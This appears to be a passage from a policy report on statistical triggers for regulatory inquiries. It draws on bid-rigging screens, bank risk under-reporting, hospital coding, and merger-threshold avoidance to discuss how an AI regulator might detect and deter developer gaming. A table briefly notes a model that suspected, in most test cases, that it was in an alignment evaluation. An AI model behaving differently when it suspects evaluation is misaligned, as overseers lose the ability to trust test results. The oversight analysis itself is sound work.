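In See-Gaster, a region of Switzerland, a statistical screen led to fines. The Swiss competition authority had data on road-building contracts but no information about collusion. *Screening for Bid Rigging* (Imhof, Karagök and Rutz, 2018) describes a method for such cases, where a cartel may include only some firms and rig only some contracts.

The authority began with the two measures above, across all the tenders, and the results were inconclusive. It then went through four steps, as the OECD recounts:

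1. It picked out tenders with a low coefficient of variation and a high relative distance.
2. It looked for a group of firms that often bid together in those tenders.
3. It checked where the contracts were, to see whether other firms were active in the area and whether a cartel there could have lasted.
4. It compared the bids of pairs of firms within the group, to see whether they took turns at submitting a low bid while the others bid high.

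The authority opened its investigation in April 2013 and closed it in July 2016. It found that firms had agreed on prices and chosen winners between 2002 and 2009, and it fined eight of them a total of about 5 million francs. According to the OECD, this was the first case to start from a statistical analysis made before any other suspicion arose.

Successive checks can turn a weak signal into a strong one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 groups of firms are cartels, and each check flags 80% of cartels and 20% of honest groups. The first check flags 16 cartels and 196 honest groups, a positive predictive value of about 8%. If the four checks are independent, about 8 cartels and fewer than 2 honest groups are flagged by all of them, which raises the positive predictive value to 84%. However, requiring all four flags misses about 12 of the 20 cartels.

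The checks aren't independent, because they use the same bids. If an innocent feature of a market makes bids cluster, several checks may give false alarms at once. An AI regulator would gain more from checks that draw on different data, such as user complaints, a random sample of conversations and the developer's own test results.

The See-Gaster case shows that a screen can find a real cartel that nobody had reported, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often the method would flag honest firms. The fines came more than three years after the case opened and seven years after the cartel ended. That delay matters less for road builders, who can still pay a fine, than for an AI developer whose model may be harming people in the meantime.

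### A test on 73 cartels

In *Public procurement cartels*, Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues (2025) wanted a screen that would work in many markets. They gathered court records on 73 proven cartels in seven European countries and matched them to public contracts. They counted a contract as collusive if a convicted firm won it while the cartel was running, and as competitive if the same firm won it after the cartel ended. This gave them 6,548 collusive and 9,068 competitive contracts.

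They then trained several programs to tell the two groups apart from features such as the number of bidders, the price and how many buyers a firm sold to. Both very few bids and very many bids suggested collusion, because some cartels hold back bids while others submit many fake ones. A rule that only flagged cases with too few bidders would miss the second kind.

The most accurate program on familiar cartels was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It did much worse on unfamiliar ones:

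| Contracts used for the test | Accuracy | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| From cartels also used in training | 84% | 12% | 0.90 |
| From cartels not used in training | 72% | 43% | 0.66 |
| From a country not used in training | 69% | 20% | 0.58 |

When Fazekas and colleagues trained and tested the program on a single cartel, as most earlier studies had done, its accuracy reached 97%. A screen tested this way would be less accurate for a regulator, which needs to find cartels that nobody has discovered yet.

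Accuracy, the share of all contracts that the program classifies correctly, is misleading when one group is much larger than the other. In this data, 58% of contracts were competitive, so a program that labeled every contract competitive would be 58% accurate. The AUC avoids this problem. It is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen collusive contract a higher score than a randomly chosen competitive one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and the program did only slightly better than that in a new country.

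Collusive contracts are probably much rarer in general than in this data. In one test on familiar cartels, the program caught 81% of collusive contracts and wrongly flagged 13% of competitive ones. If 200 of 10,000 contracts were collusive, it would catch 162 of them and flag about 1,300 competitive contracts, so only 11% of its alerts would be correct. Its overall accuracy would be 87%, while a program that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate but catch no collusion. With the 43% false positive rate for unfamiliar cartels, fewer than 5% of alerts would be correct even if the program caught every collusive contract.

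Fazekas and colleagues also ran the program on 3.3 million contracts and concluded that about a third showed a high risk of collusion. This is weak evidence that cartels are that common. The program's average risk score was 44%, close to the 42% share of collusive contracts in its training data, and programs of this kind tend to reproduce the mix they were trained on. The scores may still help an authority rank markets, but it should not treat them as probabilities.

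An AI regulator that trained a program on known incidents would have the same problem, but worse, because it would have far fewer than 73 proven cases of serious misconduct to use. The program would mostly learn what the first few cases had in common.

### What authorities have gained from screens

The OECD's review could not establish how well screens work in general. Many authorities disclose little about them, partly for fear that cartels will adapt, and few publish success rates. In a 2016 survey, 15 of 27 authorities said they did some screening.

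South Korea has the longest record. In 2006 its competition authority launched a system that scores public tenders on signs of collusion, such as few bidders and a large gap between winning and losing bids. The system gave so many high scores that officials struggled to choose which cases to investigate, but they had improved it by 2018. The authority used it to investigate and punish 3 cases from 2007 to 2017 and 13 from 2018 to 2021. Better searching and data links may explain much of the increase, but without the number of alerts, nobody can tell whether the alerts became more accurate.

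Britain's first attempt failed. In December 2017 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) released a free tool that public buyers could run on their own tenders, which combined the results of twelve tests into a suspicion score. The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells asked in the title of a 2019 article whether the tool was "Cheating at Solitaire to Sell Fool's Gold". Critics objected that the CMA had chosen the tests and their weights from theory, with no central database to check them against. Because each buyer used the tool separately, the CMA never learned what the tool had found or whether its findings were right. The CMA withdrew the tool in January 2020.

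By late 2022 the CMA was starting to use Bid Viewer, a program from Denmark's competition authority, which trains it on one set of proven cartels and tests it on another before applying it to new tenders. This testing addresses one of the objections to the British tool, but the results of Fazekas and colleagues suggest that a program that succeeds on a second set of known cartels may not do as well in a new country.

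AI regulators could repeat the British failure. If each developer ran its own alarm and kept the results, the regulator would never learn which alerts were genuine and could not correct a badly chosen threshold. To prevent this, it would need to collect every alert together with the outcome of every check.

Screens can support a case that began with other evidence, as happened in Brazil. A buyer of fire-protection services noticed that two rival bidders had given the same email address. The buyer then found a person who worked for both and had links to other firms. The competition authority ran screens on all the tenders in which these firms had bid, and found signs of collusion. A judge granted a search warrant based on the results, which is unusual in Brazil without a confession. Officials raided 14 companies and found evidence that firms had exchanged sensitive information. The case was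 still undecided when the OECD described it.

### Between the alert and the case

Each field puts something different between a statistical alert and a serious consequence:

| Field | Alert | Next step | What a case or penalty requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank models | Five or more exceptions in 250 days | The bank explains each exception | Nothing more, unless the bank shows that its model is sound |
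| Money laundering | Software flags a transaction | Bank staff, then a national unit, decide whether to pass it on | Evidence of a crime |
| Company accounts | Unusual rounding of earnings | The regulator examines the accounts | Improper accounting entries |
| Bid rigging | Bids suspiciously close together | More screens on the same firms, then often a raid | Evidence of an agreement |

In the last three fields, investigators use the statistic only to decide where to look. They then need other evidence, usually from the firm's own records. The OECD says a screen is rarely enough to prove a breach but can justify opening an investigation, because that step has a lower standard of proof. An AI regulator would be in the same position if it suspected a developer of hiding incidents or skipping promised tests.

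Bank supervisors can act on the number of exceptions alone because they don't have to prove misconduct. They raise a bank's capital requirement in proportion to that number and lower it again when the record improves. An AI regulator could respond similarly if a developer had committed to a figure, as in the earlier example of safeguards that let through only 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests. If the regulator tests 25,000 such requests, it should expect 2.5 failures, the same as the number of exceptions a bank supervisor expects in a year.

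The Basel thresholds would then have almost the same error rates as for banks. At five failures, the regulator could require a larger test and an explanation. At ten, it could require stronger safeguards until a new test supported the claim, without first proving that anyone had lied.

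## How firms game the indicators

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader point at about the same time. The more weight people give a number in decisions, he argued, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was school tests, which can show what pupils know under normal teaching but lose that value when high scores become the goal.

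Premise 4 of the case for triggers is that indicators stay reliable once they are used. If Goodhart and Campbell are right, that premise is doubtful, and how doubtful depends on how firms respond. Firms can misreport a figure, move cases into another category, stay just under the threshold, or change their conduct so that the suspicious pattern disappears.

### Misreporting the figure

A bank that is short of capital benefits from understating its value at risk, because that estimate helps set its capital requirement. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks do this, using 497 quarterly observations from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. It counted exceptions, which are days when losses exceeded the estimate.

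A bank that takes more risk should report a higher risk estimate, so an honest bank should average about 0.63 exceptions a quarter no matter how risky its trading is. The actual average was 0.54. But when a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and removed shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter, so neither a permanently poor model nor a general market crash explains the result.

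A bank's model might still fail by coincidence just when its capital runs low. To rule this out, the researchers compared banks just below and just above the line between four and five exceptions in a year, where penalties begin. A bank just below the line has a strong reason to stay there, while a bank just above it already bears many of the extra costs and has less to lose from further exceptions. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Gaming probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since a bank that has just had five exceptions is more likely to have a bad model. But the researchers argue that model quality is unlikely to change sharply between four exceptions and five.

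The study indicates that deliberate understatement was likely across the group, but it can't show that any particular bank lied. The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

The researchers could detect the understatement because each day's trading tests the bank's estimate. An AI developer's incident count has no such check, so if a developer leaves out a third of its incidents, later events won't reveal the omission unless someone else has counted them.

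### Moving cases into another category

English hospitals' death rates show how an indicator can improve without anyone falsifying the number of deaths. The *hospital standardised mortality ratio* is the number of deaths divided by the number expected for that mix of patients, multiplied by 100. A hospital with 1,100 deaths and 1,000 expected has a ratio of 110. If its staff record more patients as receiving palliative care (care for people who cannot be cured), the number of expected deaths rises. If it rises to 1,100, the ratio falls to 100, even though the same number of people have died.

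In 2007 the English health service widened its definition of palliative care. According to Straight Statistics' *The coding maze*, hospitals applied the palliative care code to 5% of deaths in 2007–08 and 11.3% in April to June 2009. Some hospitals applied it to more than half of deaths in 2008–09. The Walsall trust's mortality ratio fell by more than 30% in three years, and its medical director thought that palliative coding accounted for a third of the improvement. Basildon and Thurrock decided to recruit more coders rather than more doctors after learning that it had the worst ratio in England.

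Brian Jarman, who developed the ratio, told a public inquiry that three trusts in the West Midlands, including Walsall, had made a "concerted effort" to remove deaths from their records. The trade magazine HSJ reported that by the third quarter of 2008 the trusts were coding about 30%, almost 40% and 78% of deaths as palliative. Walsall said its coders had misread an instruction meant to correct earlier underuse of the code. The inquiry did not find dishonest manipulation, but it could not rule out gaming. It concluded that a bad ratio should still lead to a review of care, while a good one gives little reassurance.

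In *Trends in Canadian hospital standardised mortality ratios and palliative care coding 2004–2010*, Chong, Nguyen and Wilcox analysed 12.6 million hospital discharges. Canada's standardised mortality ratio leaves out patients whose main diagnosis is palliative care. The national health statistics agency began publishing it for large hospitals in 2007. Between 2004–06 and 2008–10, the average ratio fell by 8.55 points. When the researchers included palliative patients, using several methods, it fell by at most 6.35 points. They roughly estimate that palliative care coding produced at least a quarter of the apparent improvement.

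It is less clear how much of this was gaming. At hospitals with published ratios, the share of patients with a palliative code rose from 1.67% to 3.40%. At the others, which had much less reason to game the ratio, it rose from 1.78% to 3.18%. If the share would have risen equally at both groups without publication, then publication accounts for only about a fifth of the rise at the first group. New coding guidance issued in 2006 may explain much of the rest.

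A regulator can avoid the problem by ignoring the category that firms can change. England's official death indicator makes no adjustment for palliative care because trusts record it so differently, according to NHS Digital's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026). Instead, NHS Digital publishes each trust's share of palliative cases beside the indicator. A trust can no longer improve its figure by coding more patients as palliative, but one that cares for many dying patients will look worse than it is. This approach reduces gaming but produces more false positives.

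### Staying just under the line

American companies planning a merger above a certain value must notify the competition authorities and wait before completing it. Smaller mergers are exempt from notification, though the authorities can still challenge them. In 2001 Congress raised the threshold from $10 million to $50 million, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019).

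*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) used this change to study how firms behave when scrutiny is unlikely. It compared newly exempt mergers with larger ones that companies still had to report, and mergers between competitors with other mergers. Among the newly exempt deals, investigations fell to almost zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply, with no such rise among the deals that companies still had to report. Congress had raised the reporting threshold, so these firms did not need to manipulate anything to avoid scrutiny. The study shows how much the chance of scrutiny had been deterring them.

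Other firms adjust a deal to fall below the threshold. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals just below the threshold than they expected. Their summary of the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021) covers American deals from 2001 to 2019 and reports that the cluster of deals moved with the threshold, which changes every year. There was no cluster below the following year's threshold, and none in the hotel and property industries, which are always exempt. These patterns make coincidence very unlikely. The deals in the cluster were also more likely to be between direct competitors, and retail prices rose after some of them.

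*Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* reports that the authorities investigated only about 8.4% of deals within $50 million above the threshold. If firms will restructure a merger to avoid that risk and some paperwork, they will have a stronger motive to stay below a threshold that always triggers an investigation.

Some firms also disclose less about their deals. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* covers more than 123,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. About 60% of them never had a public price. Before 2001, the numbers of deals with and without a public price rose and fell together. Afterwards, the number without a public price grew by almost 50% relative to the number with one. Many lawyers had warned clients that announcing an exempt deal could draw the authorities' attention to it.

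In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft to disclose acquisitions from the previous decade that they had not been required to report. The agency found that some would have exceeded the reporting threshold if the rules had counted debt and deferred payments as part of the price. Regulators therefore have to define what counts toward a threshold as carefully as they choose the number.

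### Changing conduct so that the pattern disappears

A cartel that knows what makes its customers suspicious can set its prices to avoid suspicion. *Cartel pricing dynamics with cost variability and endogenous buyer detection* (Harrington and Chen, 2006) presents a computer model of such a cartel. The model uses no data from real markets, so it shows how a rational cartel would set prices but not how often cartels price this way.

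The buyers in the model don't look for collusion. They become suspicious when recent price changes are very unlikely given the changes they remember. The probability that they detect the cartel in any period is

φ = α₀ + α₁(1 − L)^α₂

where L compares the likelihood of the recent price changes with that of the most ordinary changes possible. If prices move as usual, L is close to 1 and only α₀ remains, which stands for detection that has nothing to do with prices, such as an employee's tip. A sudden jump brings L close to 0. The cartel chooses its prices to earn as much as it can over time, allowing for the risk of being caught.

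The cartel in the model raises its price gradually, largely regardless of its costs. Later, its price follows costs again, but much less closely than a competitive price would. The cartel avoids a sudden jump that buyers would notice, but its price becomes too steady. An authority that tested for steady prices could still suspect the cartel, just as the Swiss authority suspected bids that were too close together.

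Hiding also costs the cartel money. In a simple hypothetical market, firms sell 100 − P units a quarter at price P, and each unit costs them 20. If competition keeps the price at 20, they make no profit. A cartel's most profitable price is 60, which earns 1,600 a quarter, or 6,400 in the first year. If the cartel instead raises the price by 10 each quarter to avoid notice, it earns 700, 1,200, 1,500 and 1,600, a total of 5,000. It gives up 22% of its first-year profit and its customers pay less while the price is rising, so the indicator reduces the harm even if it never triggers an alert.

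### How AI developers might respond

Each of these methods has a plausible equivalent at an AI developer. What is documented is mostly that developers have room to game an indicator. That they would use it is conjecture:

| Possible gaming | Documented | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Defining incidents narrowly | It is unsettled whether a failure that harms many people is one incident or many | A developer would choose the definition that keeps its rate below the threshold |
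| Selecting benchmarks | GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 differed by almost 30 points between two setups | A developer would report the result least likely to raise an alert |
| Disclosing late | California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident | A developer would delay deciding that an event was an incident |
| Training just under a compute line | The EU's line is public, and developers can estimate a model's compute before training it | A developer would shrink a training run to avoid extra duties |
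| Training for the test | Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases in one test that it might be in an alignment evaluation | A developer would improve behaviour in tests and neglect it elsewhere |

Another documented fact is the European Commission's statement that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident. It shows that an incident can be missing from the official record, but not why.

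A regulator would have too few models to rely on looking for clusters just below the compute line, the method Kepler and colleagues used for mergers. If it expected 5 models just under the line and found 7, that would be the same 40% excess, but chance alone would produce 7 or more about a quarter of the time. The regulator would instead have to look at internal documents that explain why a developer chose the size of a training run.

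A developer that trains a smaller model because the law puts extra duties on larger ones isn't necessarily gaming the trigger, since legislators may have intended that response. But it is gaming the trigger if the smaller model is just as dangerous, and compute alone doesn't show whether it is.

### Why some inspections must be random

If a regulator investigates only developers whose reported figures cross the threshold, it never checks those that lie to stay below it. A simple *inspection game* shows how to fix this. In this model, a firm decides whether to cheat and a regulator decides whether to check.

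In this game, a developer's true incident rate is above the threshold. If it reports the truth, it faces an inquiry that will cost it €2 million. If it reports a lower figure and nobody checks, it pays nothing. If the regulator audits the figure and finds the lie, the developer faces the inquiry and an €18 million fine:

| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reports the truth | loses €2 million | loses €2 million |
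| Developer understates its rate | loses €20 million | loses nothing |

If the regulator audits a share p of the reports below the threshold, lying costs the developer €20 million × p on average, so honesty is cheaper when p is above 10%. In general, if an inquiry costs the developer k and the fine is f, the audit rate must exceed k / (k + f) for honesty to be cheaper. The developer must also be unable to predict which reports the regulator will audit, or it could lie in the others.

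The regulator, for its part, is tempted to audit too little. If an audit costs it €200,000 and an undetected problem does €10 million of harm, auditing is worthwhile only when more than 2% of the reports below the threshold are false. If every developer is honest, audits find nothing and look like a waste, so the regulator cuts them, and developers again have an incentive to lie. Unless the regulator binds itself to an audit rate, there is no stable outcome in which all developers are honest. In equilibrium, of the reports below the threshold, 2% are false and the regulator audits 10%. A regulator that binds itself to audit slightly more than 10% can remove the incentive to lie, but it has to defend a budget for audits that almost never find anything.

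Audits can also miss false figures. If an audit catches a false figure only half the time, the regulator must audit 20% of reports. The required rate also rises when reporting accurately would cost the developer more. If an inquiry would delay a major release and cost the developer €10 million, an audit rate of 10% no longer deters false reporting, and even perfect audits would have to cover 36% of reports. The banks that ran short of capital were in a similar position. A regulator should therefore audit more often around major releases, while still choosing reports at random.

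Five frontier developers that file quarterly produce 20 reports a year, so an audit rate of 20% means a manageable four audits. The regulator could even examine every developer each year, as Illinois will require independent auditors to do from 2028. It should still choose at random which weeks of records to open, because a developer can alter records if it knows in advance which ones will be checked. OSHA already uses random selection to inspect workplaces with low reported injury rates.

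### Secret and random thresholds

A firm can stay just below a threshold only if it knows what the threshold is. The merger deals clustered below the current year's threshold because the authorities publish it. A regulator could keep its threshold secret, as many competition authorities do with their screens, but then an honest developer couldn't tell how close it is to an inquiry or plan its staffing. Outsiders couldn't check whether the regulator treats all developers alike, and officials could quietly change the threshold to spare a favoured company. The threshold may not stay secret either, since a developer that files every quarter gradually learns which figures the regulator questions.

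A random threshold avoids some of these problems. Everyone knows the rule in advance, and a small manipulation brings only a small reward. The regulator in this report's opening example acts when the incident rate passes 3 per million. It could instead announce that it will draw each quarter's threshold at random from between 2 and 4 after developers have filed their figures. Under the fixed rule, a developer that manipulates its rate from 3.1 down to 2.9 cuts its chance of an inquiry from 100% to zero. Under the random rule, the same change cuts the chance from 55% to 45%.

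The objection is that chance then decides who faces an inquiry. An honest developer at 2.5 per million would have a 25% chance of being investigated, and a developer at 3.5 would have a 25% chance of avoiding it. Developers with the same figure would at least face the same odds, but a legislator may find it hard to explain why a company with a rate well above normal was not investigated.

How much notice companies should fairly get depends on what follows the alert. They need to know in advance what conduct can bring a fine, but they have a much weaker claim to know exactly which figure will lead an analyst to reread their reports. A secret or random threshold is therefore easiest to defend when it triggers a desk review or an audit of data, and hardest when it triggers a formal investigation. To guard against favouritism, the regulator could deposit a secret threshold with a court or an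 auditor before the figures arrive and publish it a year later.

### Raising the cost of a false figure

Heavier fines reduce the number of audits needed. In the inspection game, a fine of €38 million would lower the required audit rate from 10% to 5%. But a fine comes later than the benefit of lying. Begley and colleagues point out that a bank can understate its risk while capital is expensive and pay the penalty once it can raise money more cheaply. A developer racing to release a model may likewise lie now and pay the fine later. Sizova models a bank regulator that sets penalties and capital requirements together so that banks do better by reporting truthfully.

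Heavy fines also frighten honest firms into filing defensive reports, like those that overwhelm anti-money-laundering units. The regulator can limit this by fining firms for deliberate or reckless falsehoods, and never just for reporting a high figure.

Tracking several indicators at once forces a firm to falsify all of them consistently. The fall in English mortality ratios looked suspicious partly because, as Straight Statistics noted, the number of hospital deaths had not fallen. An AI regulator could likewise compare serious incidents with minor ones. But if a developer with 120 serious incidents and 1,000 minor ones relabels 60 of the serious ones as minor, the minor count rises by only 6%, which could easily be mistaken for chance variation. The regulator would do better to ask how many incidents the developer downgraded and reread a sample of them. Each extra indicator also adds false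 positives, so the regulator should add only those that would expose a particular kind of gaming.

Tips from employees correspond to the α₀ in Harrington and Chen's formula, the chance of detection that a firm can't lower by adjusting the indicator. An engineer who knows that a manager relabelled incidents can tell the regulator what it couldn't learn from any count. Customers' complaints also help. Harrington and Chen cite a study in which complaints from customers or government agencies exposed 13 of 49 price-fixing cases. But a cartel can make such complaints less likely by avoiding unusual prices. Some tips will be mistaken or malicious, so tips need a desk review like any other alert.

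The choice of indicator matters as much as these safeguards, because some figures are much easier to falsify than others. A hospital can change a code in seconds, while a cartel has to give up profit to alter its figures. An AI developer may find it fairly hard to understate its capability scores, since it wants customers to believe that its model is powerful, and anyone can compare a weak result shown to the regulator with a strong one in its advertising. But a developer can relabel an incident without losing sales, so the regulator should direct most of its audits at incident labels.

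## What being investigated does to a firm

Premise 5 of the case for triggers is that investigation improves conduct enough to outweigh its costs. A firm may behave better because it fears an inquiry, or because it has been through one. Researchers know far more about firms that inspectors have visited than about firms that only feared a visit.

### When the threat of an inquiry deters

In the basic economic model of deterrence, a firm breaks a rule if it expects to gain more than the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the sanction. An inquiry adds a cost of its own, because the firm has to pay lawyers and take engineers off other work whether or not it did anything wrong. Misconduct therefore costs a firm more than good conduct by

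D = (q₁ − q₀)k + q₁dF

Here q₁ is the chance of an inquiry if the firm misbehaves, and q₀ is the chance if it behaves. An inquiry costs the firm k. If the firm has misbehaved, the inquiry proves it with probability d, and the fine is F. The formula assumes that an inquiry never convicts an innocent firm.

If the regulator picks firms at random, misconduct doesn't change a firm's chance of being investigated (q₁ = q₀), so the fine deters misconduct but the cost of the inquiry doesn't. A trigger improves on this if it makes an inquiry more likely when a firm misbehaves, though false positives reduce that advantage.

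Suppose an inquiry costs a firm €2 million, the fine is €18 million, and half of the inquiries into guilty firms succeed. As in an earlier example, the regulator has 1,000 cases, of which 20 are bad, and its test catches 80% of the bad ones. It has staff for 13 inquiries and picks them from its alerts at random:

| False positive rate | Alerts | Chance of an inquiry for a guilty firm | Chance for an innocent firm | Extra cost of misconduct (D) |
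|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65 | 16% | 1% | €1.7 million |
| 1% | 26 | 40% | 0.5% | €4.4 million |

With the same fine and number of staff, a firm that could save €3 million by skipping safety tests would skip them if the false positive rate were 5% but run them if it were 1%. False positives weaken deterrence mainly by using up inquiries that guilty firms would otherwise face.

The model is less useful for predicting what a firm does after an inquiry. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) make this point about tax audits. The basic model gives little guidance on how an audit changes later tax returns, so that effect has to be estimated from data.

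### Inspections chosen by lottery

The strongest evidence comes from American workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the safety agency had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. The researchers found no effect on sales, employment, credit ratings or survival. The Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence as only moderate, because the researchers didn't know which workplaces could have been picked and had to choose the comparison group themselves.

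The same team then studied an earlier version of the programme described in the first section, which worked much like an incident-rate trigger. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA used a yearly survey of hazardous industries to list the workplaces with the highest injury rates. In 2008, a workplace made the main list if it had reported at least 11 injuries per 100 full-time workers that led to missed days, restricted duties or a transfer. The private-sector average over the decade was 2.3. Many field offices could not inspect every workplace on their list, so software chose which ones to inspect at random, which gave the researchers a fair comparison group.

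*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Being drawn in the inspection lottery reduced serious injuries by only about 3.5%, a result that chance alone would produce about 4% of the time. The 9% figure is higher because it adjusts for the lottery's partial effect on who was inspected. Within four years, 78% of the workplaces drawn had been inspected, but so had 28% of the others, so being drawn raised the chance of inspection by only about 50 percentage points.

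An earlier analysis, which followed a plan the researchers had fixed in advance, was less favourable. It found 4% fewer serious injuries at inspected workplaces, or 0.8 fewer per inspection, without adjusting for workplaces that were not drawn for inspection but were inspected anyway. Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, called this "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence" in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*.

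Even the smaller figure would justify the inspections. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a serious injury costs workers, employers and society about $54,000, so preventing 0.8 injuries is worth about $43,000. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. Employers would have to spend a very large amount on repairs to cancel the benefit.

In the same data, workplaces just above the cutoff for an inspection list had about 7% fewer serious injuries in the following year than workplaces just below it. Being above the cutoff raised the chance of inspection by about 31 percentage points, which implies that an inspection reduced injuries near the cutoff by about 22%. This is higher than the main estimate, perhaps because it covers only one year and only workplaces near the cutoff. The comparison is probably the best evidence that a statistical trigger can reduce harm.

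The reduction seems to have come from the inspections themselves. Among workplaces that weren't inspected, those just above the line were no safer afterwards than those just below it. OSHA didn't tell employers that they were on a list until an inspector arrived, and it usually changed the line from year to year, so few employers could have known that they were more likely to be inspected. The estimates are also imprecise. At the line for the main list, they are compatible with anything from 11% fewer injuries to 12% more. If an AI regulator published its threshold, all the frontier developers would understand the threat of investigation, and this study can't show how they would respond.

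A high injury rate was also an imperfect guide to where inspections would help most. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. Choosing those with the highest predicted number of injuries would have prevented nearly as many. They explain that a workplace's past record may not reflect its current hazards, and that the workplaces with the worst records are not necessarily the ones that would respond best to a visit. They could make these predictions because OSHA had inspected thousands of workplaces. An AI regulator has no such record, but before it opens an inquiry it can at least ask what the developer could change as a result.

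### Why hospital deaths fall after an alert

In England, an alert about deaths at a hospital often leads to questions from the regulator, and trusts that investigated usually reported problems with care. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) studied 172 of these alerts in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* and estimate that the risk of death fell by 61% within nine months of an alert.

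The monthly averages in the study show a smaller and faster fall:

| Period | Deaths per month | Expected deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the year before the alert | 2.42 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| Last quarter, including the month of the alert | 3.77 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
| 1 to 3 months after | 2.49 | 1.93 | 1.29 |
| 10 to 12 months after | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.14 |

The ratio fell by about 40% from the quarter of the alert to the last row. The 61% figure appears to be larger because the statistical model compares the later death rate with the rate expected if the earlier rise had continued.

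About four fifths of the fall came in the first three months, before the alert letter had typically arrived or the regulator had opened a case, so neither can explain most of it.

*Regression to the mean* could explain much of it. Hospitals trigger alerts when their results are unusually bad, which is often partly bad luck, and luck that bad seldom lasts. The AI agent company from an earlier section averages 4 incidents a quarter. If it has 9 in one quarter and triggers an alert, its expected count for the next quarter is still 4. Its incidents will probably fall by more than half even if nobody does anything, and the regulator could easily attribute the fall to its investigation.

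Regression to the mean affects genuine alerts as well as chance ones, because even a bad hospital is more likely to cross the threshold during an unlucky spell. Cecil and colleagues also left out repeat alerts for the same condition, where the problem was most likely to persist. Hospitals may also have noticed the deaths themselves and acted before the letter came, and visits to some of them supported this. If so, the improvement was real, but the alert didn't cause it.

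American hospitals give a rough idea of how much of an improvement can be illusory. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, cuts payments to hospitals that readmit more patients than expected. Hoffman and Yakusheva (2020), in *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, estimate that regression to the mean accounts for 35% to 48% of the later improvement at these hospitals, depending on the illness. For chronic lung disease, their excess readmissions fell by 3.8 percentage points, of which 1.4 would have been expected anyway. Hospitals that started with good figures got worse, which is also consistent with regression to the mean. But hospitals with more money at stake generally improved more, which suggests that the penalties had some real effect.

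*Association between regulator inspection and ratings on primary care prescribing*, a study of 6,771 English general practices, found no overall change in how doctors prescribed antibiotics, sleeping pills and anti-inflammatory drugs in the six months after an inspection. The gap between the best-rated and worst-rated practices narrowed, but regression to the mean could also have produced this.

An AI regulator should therefore be slow to claim success when a developer's incident rate falls after an inquiry. It could compare the developer with another that fell just short of the threshold, as the workplace study did. With five developers this would be a weak test, but better than comparing a developer with its own worst quarter.

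### What firms learn from a tax audit

An investigation can also lead a firm to expect that the next one is a long way off. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, used American tax records and company accounts to follow corporations after an audit. They found that the corporations gradually became more aggressive in avoiding tax for a few years and then cut back sharply.

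DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2013), in *The Impact of Legal Enforcement*, say that this pattern fits companies that respond strategically and revise their estimate of audit risk. A company that thinks the tax authority visits about once every five years may take more risks just after a visit and become careful again when the next one seems due. According to the paper, people in laboratory experiments also tend to evade more tax right after an audit.

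Individual taxpayers respond better, at least at first. In *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (2018), DeBacker and colleagues studied audits that the tax authority assigned at random between 2006 and 2009. People paid substantially more tax in the years after an audit, but the effect was short-lived when the authority had no independent source of information about their income, such as employer reports. Audits also had less effect on sophisticated taxpayers.

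Frontier developers are more like the taxpayers who changed least, because they are sophisticated and supply most of the regulator's information. To make an inquiry's effect last, the regulator would need independent data, such as user complaints or its own tests. It should also avoid giving a developer a predictable quiet period after an inquiry, and could do so with the random audits described in the previous section.

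### Cartels that never form

Successful deterrence is hard to measure because nobody records the cartels that firms decided not to form, so researchers have relied partly on surveys. The CMA's *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026) cites survey estimates that 5 to 28 cartels are deterred for each one caught. It adds that good enforcement might prevent more than half of the potential harm from cartels, and that authorities probably detect fewer than a fifth of cartels.

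These figures are at least compatible. If authorities catch one cartel in five, then for each one caught, another four operate undetected and between 5 and 28 never form. Enforcement would then prevent 50% to 85% of the cartels that firms would otherwise form. If authorities catch only one in ten, the lower figure drops to about 33%.

The range is wide because respondents have to judge what would have happened without enforcement. The CMA also cites the figures in a paper arguing for more action on bid rigging. Even so, the surveys suggest that deterrence could be worth more than the cases themselves, and a regulator that counted only what its inquiries uncovered would miss this.

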